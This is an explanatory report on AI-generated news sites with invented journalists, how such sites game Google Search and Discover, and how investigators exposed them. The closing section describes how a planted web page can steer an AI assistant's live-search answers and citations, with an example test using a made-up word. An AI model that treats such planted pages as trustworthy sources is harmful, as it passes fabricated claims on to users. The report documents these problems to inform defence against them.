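Domestic campaigns can use the same format. NPR found ten sites that each promoted one Democratic House candidate. A site built for another purpose can also switch to political promotion. Kevin DeLuca, a Yale professor who studies pink slime, told Payne that outlets like the Standard have "obvious political uses". The operator already has somewhere to publish an article for a campaign that wants good publicity or a company that wants to sway opinion.

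### Human readers or machines

| Operator | Known costs | What the operator gains | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapin | $10 for a domain, 15 minutes to build a site | Search standing, possible sale of the site | More than 44,000 visitors to 17 sites in total |
| Brown Brothers Media | Six-figure sum for Silicon Canals, more than 25 staff | Display advertising | About 64 million visits a month |
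| Prism | Four employees for more than 200 sites | Advertising | No figure |
| Dougan and Storm-1516 | No figure | Spread of pro-Russian claims | No figure |

At its estimated rate, Brown Brothers Media received as many visits in half an hour as Chapin's 17 sites did in their whole existence. It needed those visits to earn money from advertising. Advertisers pay to reach people, so an article that only software reads should earn nothing unless the publisher passes off the software as human. An assistant that summarises a Prism story gives the user less reason to open it, just as Prism gives its own readers less reason to visit UpNorthLive. If people move from search results to assistants' answers, businesses like Brown Brothers Media and Prism should become less profitable.

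A site meant to improve a person's search results can work with few readers. Google has to index a page and rank it for the person's name. An employer or landlord who searches for that name then sees a journalist's profile in the results and may never click on it. Selling a site for its domain authority depends even less on readers, because the buyer is paying for how search engines treat the domain. A dozen visitors per page would be far too few for an advertising business, but a site with that little traffic could still succeed at either of these purposes.

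A site can politically influence people who never visit it, because a politician, a popular social media account or an AI assistant can repeat its stories. Mahadevan pointed out that on social media people often see only an image and a headline, with no indication of whether the source is credible. DeLuca said that researchers have found little traffic on pink slime sites, but that this doesn't mean the sites have no effect. Schorsch, whose articles the Standard appears to have copied, fears that future language models will learn from sites like the Standard and give people poor answers about political news.

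These differences also determine what would stop each operator. If advertisers refused to appear on AI-written sites, Brown Brothers Media and Prism would lose their income, but Chapin and the Russian networks would barely be affected. Removal from Google's index would hurt Chapin as much as Brown Brothers Media, since he was trying to get a place in the search results. A propaganda site could survive removal as long as people with large followings kept sharing its links.

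## Why a byline or masthead no longer shows who is accountable

Readers usually assume that the person named above an article wrote it and that someone will answer for it if it is wrong. Many also take the name as a sign that the article is probably true. In ordinary newsrooms, one of these things is often true without the others. A minister who signs an opinion piece drafted by an aide answers for it without having written it, and a real reporter can get a story wrong. An article under an invented name can also be accurate, particularly if the site reworded it from a newspaper that did the reporting.

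A news agency can be accountable for a story even when its writer isn't named. The Winnipeg Free Press ran *Byline or bot?* (Karadeglija, 2026), a story about AI-generated journalists from the news agency The Canadian Press, under the reporter's name. The website paNOW ran the same story under the agency's name alone (The Canadian Press, 2026). A paNOW reader can't tell who wrote it but can complain to the agency, which knows who did.

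Accountability matters most to the people in a story, while a reader who doubts the story can look for the facts elsewhere. John Sherman, whose clients Acutus contacted, needed an editor who could correct or withdraw what the site had published, but the site didn't name one.

### Why names used to be better evidence

Readers can't directly observe whether a newsroom is honest, so they rely on signs such as a byline or masthead. Economists analyse such signs with a theory from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which newer papers such as *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) still cite. In Spence's example, a degree can help employers who cannot see how able an applicant is, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job, as long as able people find it easier to get. If anyone could get a degree easily, employers would learn nothing from it.

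By the same reasoning, bylines and mastheads separate honest outlets from false ones under two conditions. An honest outlet must gain more from displaying them than they cost, and a false outlet must pay more for them than it gains. The honest outlet still meets its condition easily, because it already employs the reporters and printing their names is almost free. For a false outlet, the cost includes both the work of making the names convincing and the risk of exposure. Inventing staff is worthwhile when

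G > k + pL

where G is the operator's gain from the names, k is the cost of making them convincing, p is the chance of exposure and L is the operator's loss if that happens.

Making a false byline look like a working journalist's used to be expensive because someone had to write enough plausible articles to go under it. The South Florida Standard, whose invented editor was Sofia Delgado, published about 90 articles a month. At an assumed $10 for each rewritten article, human writers would have cost its owner $900 a month. In the demonstration that WLRN described, Drew Chapin needed only a $10 domain name and 15 minutes. If his time was worth $40 an hour, the total cost was about $20. Inventing more staff would hardly have raised it, since one prompt produced the whole masthead.

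Portraits are also easy to get. Futurism reporters found the face of "Damon Ward", an invented Sports Illustrated writer, for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots, according to a copy of their investigation posted on downes.ca. Other websites generate faces for free.

The risk of exposure does little to deter an anonymous owner. If Chapin had stood to lose only the site, L would have been another $20, the cost of building a replacement. Faking would then have paid at any gain above $40, even if software eventually caught every such site, though catching the sites early would reduce the gain. An owner with a registered company or a valuable title has much more to lose, so making owners identifiable should deter false names more than catching a larger share of anonymous sites would.

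The risk of exposure won't deter every publisher. Brown Brothers Media paid six figures for a single title and still used invented writers, presumably because it thought exposure was unlikely or the traffic was worth the risk.

Nobody seems to have measured how much less readers now learn from a byline, but two studies of hiring have measured how much less employers learn from a cover letter. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a platform for short-term remote work, gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a letter for each job in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), one of the two studies, examined more than five million applications from before and after the launch. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52 percent. GPT-4 may explain some of the drop, since it came out a month before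 the tool.

The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. A real reporter at a new local site has the same problem when invented reporters at other sites have equally good biographies. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which letters revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

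Employers on Freelancer.com adapted by relying more on workers' records. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform bases on past work, rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues warn that this could favour established workers over newcomers. If readers and search engines adapt in the same way, they will favour old news titles over new ones. That would hurt honest start-ups and make old titles more attractive to buyers like Brown Brothers Media, because a purchased domain keeps its history after the people who built it leave.

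### Invented people, borrowed careers and AI "correspondents"

Hoodline, a US local news site founded in 2014, was using invented bylines before most of the sites described so far. Techdirt's *Yet Another Company Caught Using 'AI' To Quietly Create Fake Journalists* quotes a CNN report that archived pages gave Hoodline's AI authors realistic headshots and personal histories. One of them, "Nina", was supposedly a Bay Area native and a long-time writer. In Florida, a Hoodline article bylined "Ethan Anderson" recycled a Miami New Times story about an investigation into a deadly police raid, according to that newspaper's *Robo-Reporting*. Hoodline later put a small "AI" badge on such articles, but Techdirt pointed out that readers still couldn't tell how much of an article AI had written or whether the named author existed.

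Nearly 7,000 posts on Slay News, a site that often publishes false stories about health and politics, carry the name of an invented person, Frank Bergman. His profile describes a political and economic journalist on the US east coast. *Slay News’ Frank Bergman isn’t a real person*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, found nobody who matched. When its investigators overlaid the portraits of the site's four authors, the eyes lined up, which is common in computer-generated faces. A Slay News representative who used Bergman's name didn't answer their questions. The site's domain dates from October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so people may have written many of the articles even though the byline is invented.

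Space Daily invented a NASA engineer, "Dr. Katherine Chen", who had supposedly spent fifteen years designing autonomous systems for deep space missions. Tangermann reports that the site also made up a "Dr. James Whitfield", an aerospace medicine researcher at the European Space Agency. Such credentials make a signed article look expert, but they also give investigators an institution to ask. The European agency told Futurism that it had no record of Whitfield ever working there. NASA declined to comment on Chen, but its website did not mention her.

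John M. Anderson really did work for The Washington Post and Politico. A site called Berawang News stole his name and career for the byline of an article about Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. Another site, Sriwijaya News, credited the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day on subjects including soccer and Bitcoin prices. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism discovered both cases in the autumn of 2025 because the articles contained invented quotes or statistics, according to CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025). The Berawang article attributed invented quotes to the center's director, Emily Bell, whom it called "Dr. Emily Bell".

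A search for Anderson's name finds a real career, so a reader who checks may come away more convinced. The theft also directs complaints to someone who cannot correct the article. Anderson asked by email why the operators didn't simply say they used AI: "Why swipe someone’s identity, thinking it will lend you an air of credibility". CJR had no reason to believe any of these sites drew much traffic, but someone looking up Anderson or Bell could still find the false material.

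We News, a site that covers more than 100 Canadian cities but whose owner, AZ Medias Ltd, is in Hong Kong, has presented AI personas as correspondents. In *‘The theft is blatant’*, Lafontaine reported for the northern Canadian newspaper Nunatsiaq News that the site had 121 AI "journalists". One of them, Leah Qammaniq, was described as an Inuk raised in the North who understood Nunavut's issues first-hand. Her articles reworked stories by Nunatsiaq News, CBC North and Nunavut News. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026) reports that CBC found two more Indigenous personas, Kaylee Johns, "a member of Yukon First Nation", and Warren Lafferty, "of Dene heritage".

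We News did disclose its use of AI, but accounts differ on how clearly. The Canadian Press says that We News clearly labelled the journalists' profiles as AI-generated. Ahmed Al-Rawi, who studies disinformation at Simon Fraser University, told Nunatsiaq News that readers saw a human face with each article and had to read the fine print to learn that AI was involved. Both descriptions can be right, because someone who follows a link to an article may never open the author's profile. The label also conflicts with the biography, which describes a childhood in the North that a program cannot have had. A reader who learns that AI wrote the article has no reason to credit it with first-hand knowledge of Nunavut.

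The publisher did not answer reporters' questions. Emails from Nunatsiaq News and The Canadian Press to the site's contact address bounced, and CBC wrote several times without a reply. The site listed David Dragesco as its publisher. Nunatsiaq News tried to contact a search-engine specialist of that name and got no reply. AZ Medias also publishes that specialist's business website. Both newsrooms tried the site's chat function, which supposedly let visitors question the correspondents, and got error messages.

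### Unsigned journalism and known publishers

Readers can hold someone accountable for a story even if it doesn't carry the reporter's real name. The Economist prints most of its articles without bylines, and reporters in dangerous places sometimes use pseudonyms. In both cases, the publisher knows who wrote the article, chose to print it and has a reputation to lose. A rule that treated every unsigned or pseudonymous story as suspect would penalise such journalism, and any synthetic newsroom could satisfy the rule by making up a name.

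A known publisher can still act on an article whose byline is false, as the case of "Daniel Robson" shows. Several Canadian outlets had published Robson's work. In September 2026 an editor at Türkiye Today, a Turkish news site, asked Les Perreaux, editor-in-chief of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, to vouch for the freelancer. Perreaux realised he couldn't and raised the alarm in a post on 24 September. The Canadian outlets then took the articles down. Türkiye Today concluded that the persona seemed to have been created to attack Moroccan dissidents. Anyone the articles attacked could have complained to a real editor, even though the reporter did not exist.

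Like Slay News, Brown Brothers Media used invented reporters, but it had a known publisher. Its founders' names were public, so Harrison Dupré and Christian knew whom to question, and the company eventually admitted the deception. Nobody at Slay News has accepted responsibility.

However, naming a company is not enough. We News named both a company and a publisher, but nobody there replied. Paul Deegan, president of the publishers' group News Media Canada, told Nunatsiaq News that suing over copied articles was unrealistic for many newsrooms, partly because it is hard to serve legal papers across borders. In the signalling argument, a company that nobody can reach or sue has a small L even if its name is on the page. Google may have imposed the only sanction so far, as We News seemed to have disappeared from its search results by early October.

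A reporter's real name still has some value even when the publisher is known. Readers can look up the reporter's earlier work and conflicts of interest, and a reporter with a career to protect has a reason to be careful. Publishers also need to know who their writers are. According to the Futurism investigation on downes.ca, AdVon, the company behind the fake Sports Illustrated writers, often used the same invented writer at several publishers. A publisher that buys articles this way can withdraw them after a complaint, but it can't ask the author how the mistakes happened.

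### Checks that still work

Investigators exposed these sites with fairly ordinary methods. AI has weakened some of them much more than others.

| Check | Case in which it helped | Is AI making it cheaper to fake? |
|---|---|---|
| Work history outside the site | South Florida Standard | Yes |
| Looking for signs of a generated portrait | Slay News | Yes |
| Reply to an email | We News, whose address bounced | Yes |
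| Shared source code | South Florida Standard and two sister sites | Probably |
| Live call | "Daniel Robson", who refused one | To some extent |
| Asking the named employer or person | Whitfield, Anderson | Hardly |
| Company and domain registers | Slay News | Hardly |
| Shared advertising accounts | Slay News | Hardly |

A missing work history is still a good warning sign, but a long one is now weaker evidence that a person exists. Some of Chapin's invented reporters had personal websites that confirmed their jobs. Futurism's *It's Called Marketing* (2026) describes four apparently invented finance writers who had links to a publicity firm and promoted cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost. Being quoted as an expert is no stronger evidence than being published. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, exposed a psychology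 expert who existed only online. Each article or quote can help an invented person get the next one, and AI makes the articles, comments and pitches easier to write.

The overlay that exposed Slay News's portraits relies on older face generators putting the eyes in nearly the same position every time. Newer image models can pose a face in any way the user asks. A reverse image search can find the source of a copied photograph, but a newly generated face has no earlier copy to find.

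An unanswered email suggests that nobody is in charge of a publication, but a reply can now come from a program or from people who hide their identities. Tom's Hardware reported that the Acutus "reporter" who wrote to sources appears to have been a program. Chapin's administrators replied to the Florida Trib without giving their names, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found an agency pitching stories to journalists through invented staff.

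A live conversation is harder to fake, though software can now alter a face or voice during a call. Robson's refusal of a video call convinced Perreaux that something was wrong. The refusal alone would have been weaker evidence, because a reporter in hiding might have good reasons to refuse, but Perreaux also found signs of AI in the material Robson had sent. Formal identity checks could settle more of these cases, but a telephone call to a named editor already provides stronger evidence than an email.

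The most durable checks trace the site's owner instead of the reporter. Slay News gave a US address, but its domain registration pointed to East Sussex in England. Science Feedback then looked up the two advertising codes in the site's pages, which identify the accounts that receive advertising money. Three other domains used one of the same two codes. An operator can use AI to invent many reporter biographies but still needs an account to collect the money. Operators could defeat this check by opening a separate account for each site, though that would take more paperwork. The check also doesn't work on propaganda or reputation sites that carry no advertising.

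The investigators next used the site's robots.txt file to find its sitemap, a list of pages for search engines. The sitemap included a page for a readers' poll that could not be reached from the site itself. The page's code contained the email address of a web designer, Paul Roughsedge. Companies House, the UK's company register, listed him as a director of One Fox Digital, which had created Neon Nettle, another site known for false stories. Roughsedge denied any involvement with Slay News. After the report appeared, a reader pointed out a copyright complaint that a company called Evil Corp Ltd had filed on the site's behalf. Companies House lists Roughsedge as the director of a company with that name. This makes his denial harder to accept, but it does not establish who writes as Frank Bergman.

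Much of that trail depended on carelessness, as did the shared source code that led to Chapin. An operator could easily avoid sharing code by asking an AI assistant to write each site from scratch, so shared code will probably become a less useful clue. Company registers should remain more useful, since inventing a reporter does not create a legal entity. But they can still lead to a company that does not reply, and privacy services can hide who registered a domain.

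These checks also take far more work than producing the fakes. Kelly McBride of the Poynter Institute told the Florida Trib that the only way to address the South Florida Standard was to "find somebody who actually controls the keys to this website". Finding that person took work by the Trib and a podcast team, as well as Casey Frechette's examination of the site's code.

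## How the sites get into search results and news feeds

Nobody at Google has to approve a website before its articles appear in search results or news feeds. In its guide to Search, Google describes three automated stages: crawling, indexing and serving results. In the last stage, Google matches a user's query to the stored pages and ranks them using factors such as the user's location and device. Google accepts no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking, and doesn't guarantee that a page will get through any stage.

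Google ranks pages mainly one by one but also uses some site-wide signals, according to its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). In its current spam policies, Google says it generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain. An article on a long-established domain therefore has an advantage over the same article on a domain registered last week. Search consultants try to estimate this advantage with domain authority scores, though Google says those scores don't correspond to any of its own signals.

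Google News and Google Discover each select articles separately from the index. Google News gathers reporting on current events, as do the News tab and the "Top stories" box in Search. Discover, the feed on Android phones and in Google's apps, recommends articles based on a user's searches and other activity, so a story can reach people who didn't search for it.

Publishers don't have to apply to appear in Google's search results or news feeds. Google finds news sites automatically and requires them to comply with its content policies. Publisher Center, a tool for managing a publication's material, is optional and doesn't affect eligibility, according to Google News Initiative's *Submit, manage, and monetize your news with Publisher Center*. For news features, Google (2021) also wanted a site to have "a consistent history of producing original news-related content". Discover is more open,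 since it can show any indexed page that meets its standards, which don't specifically mention AI-generated text, as Waugh (2025) pointed out in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* for the trade publication Press Gazette.

### What Google asks about authors

Google asks its quality raters, who judge samples of search results, to look for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness (E-E-A-T) in a source. Google (2022) added "experience" to its rater guidelines to reward first-hand knowledge, such as having used a product or visited a place. Raters typically compare results from the current version of Search with those from a proposed improvement. The guidelines don't directly influence rankings. A rater who spotted an invented reporter would help Google assess its software, but that rating alone wouldn't lower the site's ranking.

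Google's news policies are more specific. News sources "should provide" clear dates and bylines, contact details, and information about the authors, the publisher and the company behind the content. Google's *Discover content policies* contain the same list. To assess this, Google's systems also look for details such as author biographies with credentials, a mission statement, staff pages, owners and sources of funding (Google, 2021). A missing byline does not necessarily count against an otherwise authoritative source.

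None of these documents describes a check that the named people exist. Google (2023) asks for "accurate author bylines", but a program can detect a byline and a biography without verifying either. The site that Drew Chapin's AI assistant built in 15 minutes had much of what Google lists. Under the published criteria, a new site with no reputation benefits more from an invented staff than from an empty staff page.

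Google may run checks that it doesn't publish, since a full description would help people evade them. If so, those checks didn't stop Brown Brothers Media, which used invented writers while getting much of its traffic from Google.

Operators can also name false authors in structured data, as Brown Brothers Media did, and link each name to a profile page. Publishers write this data themselves, so an invented reporter gets the same label as a real one. Discover doesn't require the data, according to a reply to *How to Get Google Discover* (Sachin, 2024) on Google's help forum.

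### Old addresses and copied news

When the owner of a web address stops paying for it, anyone can buy it, and other sites may keep linking to it for years. Jean-Marc Manach told Waugh that most of the French operators he tracks buy expired domains that Google News or, preferably, Discover used to index. They install a page design that loads quickly on phones and look for topics trending on social networks. Then they publish several articles on each topic, with large pictures and clickbait headlines, and hope that one will "pop" on Discover.

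Some operators also post their articles in Facebook groups or buy clicks from firms that sell fake traffic. They call this the "spark" (*étincelle*). Discover takes into account whether people click on a link. If the feed counts those clicks as real interest, it shows the article to more people, some of whom click on it too.

The web addresses of defunct newspapers are an obvious target for the operators of these sites. Until at least 2014, washingtonindependent.com belonged to a real news site. By 2024 it carried articles on celebrities with underbites and on tax avoidance, and at least three articles contained a chatbot's remark about its "knowledge cutoff", according to WORLD's *Chatbot news network*. The former address of the Washington News-Reporter, a paper in Georgia, has carried posts about matcha tea, engagement rings and online gaming in Pennsylvania, according to Twin Cities Business'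 *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*.

In a 2025 investigation, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that a new generation of content farms was using AI to produce clickbait on forgotten web addresses and was "getting help from Google" (quoted in beSpacific, *AI-generated news sites spout viral slop from forgotten URLs*). The sites included dormant news outlets that new publishers had taken over. Manach said that French or French-speaking operators ran all of them (Waugh, 2025, *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*). He also said that the French market had become so crowded that some operators were starting to target other countries.

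An operator can get a constant supply of topical stories by copying real outlets. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* reported in January 2024 that AI-written rip-offs of other outlets' articles were appearing in Google News. Google replied that it tries to keep spam out but doesn't focus on whether a person or an AI wrote an article. Under that approach, an AI-detector score alone would not disqualify a site.

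### BNN Breaking

BNN Breaking reached further than most copying operations because established companies and newspapers helped spread its stories. The technology entrepreneur Gurbaksh Chahal ran the site for about two years, until it went dormant in April 2024. It claimed a worldwide staff of "seasoned" journalists and ten million visitors a month. As early as January 2023, the pseudonymous researcher Conspirador Norteño found that much of its coverage was lightly reworded articles from mainstream outlets, according to Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham*.

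The New York Times investigated BNN in 2024. beSpacific's *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site* quotes the investigation at length, including its description of individual BNN journalists publishing lengthy stories as often as several times a minute. The Washington Post, Politico and The Guardian had all linked to BNN's articles, and Google News often showed them. Search engines have long treated links from respected sites as a sign of quality, so the three outlets may have improved BNN's ranking without meaning to.

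Microsoft licensed BNN's articles for its news portal, MSN.com, and shared the advertising revenue, an arrangement it also had with Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. MSN featured a misleading BNN story with a photograph of the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning, who sued for defamation. Microsoft didn't comment on the story or the lawsuit but said it had ended the licence. Microsoft could have asked to speak to some of BNN's journalists before it signed the licence, whereas Google's automated index can add a site without anyone at the company knowing that it exists.

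Conspirador Norteño suggested that BNN closed because Google had pushed it down the search results in March 2024. The timing fits, but nobody has confirmed the reason. A successor called Trimfeed started at about the time BNN closed, with many of the same names on its articles. It stopped publishing after the Times reporters connected it to BNN.

### False stories in Discover

In October 2025 Malcolm Coles, a consultant who helps publishers find readers, noticed that invented stories about government rules were among the most successful items in the British version of Discover. One announced new driving licence rules for people over 62. Waugh reported an estimate that Discover users had viewed it 41 million times, and that two false stories about the state pension age had passed ten million views. He wrote that the publishers' sites had "emerged from nowhere overnight".

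The 41 million figure comes from commercial tools that estimate what Discover shows. Coles said these tools aren't perfect because each user's feed is different. The figure probably includes repeated showings to the same users, since 41 million separate people would be more than half of the UK's population, and many people don't use Discover. Users who saw a headline in the feed also didn't necessarily open the article.

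Waugh wrote that the posts would have earned their creators tens of thousands. If one showing in twenty led to a visit, 41 million showings would bring about two million visits. At two dollars per thousand page views, the rate assumed above for Space Daily, those visits would earn roughly $4,100. The operators would have needed more clicks or higher-paying advertising to reach Waugh's figure, but even $4,100 is a large return on one made-up article.

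Google replied that its systems kept "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover and kept Search "99% spam-free". The 99% figure is for Search, while the false stories were in Discover. It also doesn't show how many people the remaining spam reaches. If Google means that 99 of every 100 pages are clean, a feed could still show the remaining page millions of times.

More of these stories appeared in November. One promised free television licences to people over 60 and was visible to an estimated 2.95 million people. Its domain, "mountainbrooksolarproject", had apparently once belonged to something unrelated, and Coles thought the spammers were probably buying lapsed domains. Copies of such stories also appeared on sites named after a school and an events business. This time Google told Waugh that it was "actively working on a fix".

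Manach had found the same thing in France earlier that year. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) says Discover had recommended false reports that banknotes would cease to exist, that grandparents could no longer give money to their grandchildren, and that the government would take savings to pay for the war in Ukraine. Fifteen AI-written sites had been among Discover's top 50 news sites in France, several of them for months in a row.

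### How much gets through

The best audience figures come from France. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, combined Manach's list with records collected automatically from 20,000 people on Médiamétrie's panel. They selected 251 sites because each had appeared among the thousand that Discover recommended most. In October 2025, 15.7 million people visited at least one of them. Counted as a single publication, the group would have been the eighth most visited news site in France, though this ranking compares the combined audience of well over a hundred sites with the audiences of individual titles.

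Google, excluding Gmail, was the last site people had used before 77 percent of visits to these sites. Meta's services were second, at 10 percent. The figures don't show whether people clicked a link on those services, and they don't separate Google Search from Discover. The researchers also chose the sites for their success in Discover, so Google's share may be smaller for other AI-written sites. Even so, Google was by far the largest source of readers for the sites studied.

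The visits were short:

| Per day, October 2025 | News sites | AI-written sites in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Time per visitor | 11 minutes 14 seconds | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| Pages per visitor | 10 | 3 |

Measured by visitors multiplied by time spent, the AI-written sites received about one percent as much attention as the news sites. Of the AI-written sites that anyone on the panel visited, 87 percent had fewer than 250,000 visitors in the month, while six had more than two million each. Readers over 65 made up 43 percent of the AI-written sites' daily audience, compared with 35 percent for news sites, which helps explain why operators publish so much about pensions.

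Google's selection looks more effective when measured by site than by publisher. The 251 sites that reached the Discover ranking were under three percent of the 8,900 Manach had listed, but they belonged to 85 of the roughly 200 publishers he had identified, or about two in five. An operator with dozens of cheap sites can afford to have nearly all of them fail. The site count also somewhat overstates Google's effectiveness, because many sites on the list exist mainly to link to other sites and may never have tried to get into Discover.

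Successful filtering is hard to observe from outside. Chapin got weak results and Acutus had almost no readers, which is consistent with ranking systems that usually give unknown sites little traffic. Journalists notice a false story when millions of people see it, but they have no reason to write about the thousands of others that nobody sees. The published cases therefore make Google's failure rate look higher than it is, although they show how large a single failure can be.

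### Google's spam policies

On 5 March 2024 Google announced three policies that bear on these sites. They apply whether people or software produced the content.

| Policy | What Google prohibits | A case it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse | Making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value for users | The link farms on Manach's list |
| Expired domain abuse | Buying an expired domain and filling it with low-value content, mainly to manipulate rankings | The television licence story, if Coles is right about the domain |
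| Site reputation abuse | Publishing third-party content on a site mainly because that site already ranks well | Articles that an outside supplier places on a famous magazine's site |

Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. Google finds most violations automatically, but its reviewers can also penalise a site by hand, which the company calls a manual action. If an operator keeps trying to get round the rules, for example by moving to a new site, as BNN's operators apparently did, Google can bar the operator's sites from Top stories and Discover.

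All three policies depend on the publisher's purpose, which outsiders can rarely prove. None of them prohibits invented authors. When Google reviews a suspected case of site reputation abuse, it asks whether there are "indications that contest the stated authorship", but only for third-party content on someone else's site. A separate rule against fraud covers sites that attract users "on false pretenses". This could apply to an invented newsroom, though Google's examples are fake businesses and fake customer support.

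Google's rules on expired domains and third-party content do not cover what Brown Brothers Media did with Silicon Canals and Space Daily. Both were working publications when the company bought them, so their domains had not expired. The company then published on sites it owned, so its articles were not third-party content. The remaining rule is the one against scaled content abuse. To apply it, Google would have to conclude that the company made the articles mainly to manipulate rankings and that they gave readers little value.

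### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Google enforces the policies partly through spam updates, which change its detection systems. One ran from 26 August to 22 September 2025, according to the trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2025). The next, in March 2026, took less than a day (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)*, 2026). Others ran from 24 to 26 June (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out*, 2026) and from 18 to 21 August (Google, *August 2026 spam update*, 2026). Google called the March and June updates "normal" and did not announce how many sites they affected. In May 2026, it also extended the policies to attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Search (Gizmodo, *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*).

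Discover got its own update in February 2026, which Google (2026) said would show users more content from websites in their own country, less clickbait, and more original articles from sites with expertise in the subject. Google judges expertise topic by topic, so a local newspaper with a gardening section can count as having expertise in gardening, while a film site with one gardening article probably can't. If applied in Britain, these changes should hurt a French operator who writes about British pensions on a solar project's old web address. But the update first covered only English-language users in the United States, where the rollout finished on 27 February, according to Google's *February 2026 Discover update* (2026).

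French audience figures therefore can't show whether the Discover update worked. They are more useful for judging the March spam update, which applied to all languages and locations. The share of the French population visiting the sites that Médiamétrie followed still grew by more than half between October 2025 and April 2026. The audience might have grown even more without the spam update, but the update clearly didn't bring it back down to its earlier level.

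Google has relaxed one of the three policies, the one on site reputation abuse, in Europe. Publishers had complained that penalties under it were hitting ordinary sponsored sections, and the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* reported that Google stopped applying manual actions under the policy on 30 August 2026 to results for users in the European Economic Area. Google may instead treat a section as separate from the rest of the site and rank it on its own merits. The change matters little for most synthetic newsrooms, which publish on their own domains, but companies that place AI-written articles on a respected publication's site no longer risk a manual penalty under this policy in Europe.

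Google has often acted against these sites only after outsiders found them. HUMAN Security, a company that investigates online fraud, uncovered an operation it named Pushpaganda, which used AI-written articles to get into Google Discover. The operation persuaded readers to allow browser notifications, then used them to send fake legal threats and financial scams. At its peak, its domains generated 240 million bid requests in a week, according to PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover*. A bid request is an automatic offer of advertising space, and one visit can produce many, so the number of victims was far lower. Google deployed a fix after HUMAN gave it a list of all 113 domains. Brown Brothers Media's sites disappeared from Google News only after Futurism exposed the company.

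## How an AI assistant comes to cite such a site

An AI assistant can answer a question from what its language model learned in training, from web pages it looks up at that moment, or from both. Training ends before the model is released and leaves no reliable record of which page a piece of information came from. A citation to a synthetic newsroom therefore normally comes from live search, in which the assistant finds current pages, takes text from them and can link to them.

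*I invented a fake word to prove you can influence AI search*, a small test by LLMrefs, a company in the AI-search business, illustrates the difference. Its author asked ChatGPT about "glimmergraftorium", a word he had made up, and ChatGPT correctly replied that it did not exist. He then published a definition on his personal website. A few days later, once Google had indexed the page, ChatGPT repeated his definition and cited the page as its only source. That was too soon for ChatGPT to have learned the word through training.

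People often confuse what an assistant finds through live search with what its model learned in training. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a journalist who got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to tell users that the journalist was very good at eating hot dogs, a result that live search would be enough to explain. The distinction matters for removal. An assistant should eventually stop finding a site that its search provider drops from the index, but whatever the model learned from the site in training stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

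### From the question to the citation

The assistant first decides whether to search. ChatGPT searches automatically when a question might benefit from information on the web, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites earlier audits in which assistants answered without searching.

The assistant then rewrites the question into search queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After looking at the first results, it may send narrower queries. It can also add the user's city, which it estimates from their internet address, or facts it has remembered about them. Google calls its version "query fan-out". The model generates several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn also becomes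 "best herbicides for lawns". The wording of the queries makes some pages more likely to appear than others, before the assistant has chosen any sources.

Google's AI features then take candidate pages from its ordinary index, using its core ranking systems. A page must be indexed and eligible to appear with a snippet, and the site must be included in a setting for AI features in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. The AI features therefore rely on the information about a publisher used in Google's ranking, including any gaps in that information.

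ChatGPT sometimes relies on outside search companies to find pages, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what information they provide about a publisher. Search Engine Land reports a test in which ChatGPT-User, a crawler that visits pages during a conversation, fetched content from bait pages. The trade site concluded that ChatGPT gets its results from third-party services and then opens the pages it has selected. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT search launched in 2024, it also used material that partner publishers supplied directly. A site doesn't need a partnership, since "any public website can appear", according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*.

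After retrieving pages, the assistant has to choose passages from them. It could read the byline, follow the link to the staff page and search for the reporter's earlier work. Google says only that its systems review the specific information on the retrieved pages. OpenAI says ranking depends on "a number of factors" meant to surface reliable and relevant information, but doesn't list them. Neither company describes checking an author. An assistant that opens only the article may retrieve a reporter's name and nothing else about the outlet.

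Finally, the model writes the answer and the software attaches links. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results, "can and will make mistakes", and advises users to look up important information in more than one place.

### Why a synthetic newsroom can win

A weak page does best in a data void, a question on which few good pages exist. Small towns, little-known people and new rumours all produce them. "Glimmergraftorium" was a complete void because a single page contained everything on the web about it. Real voids are usually partial, as when a newspaper covers a story well but leaves out the detail a user asks about.

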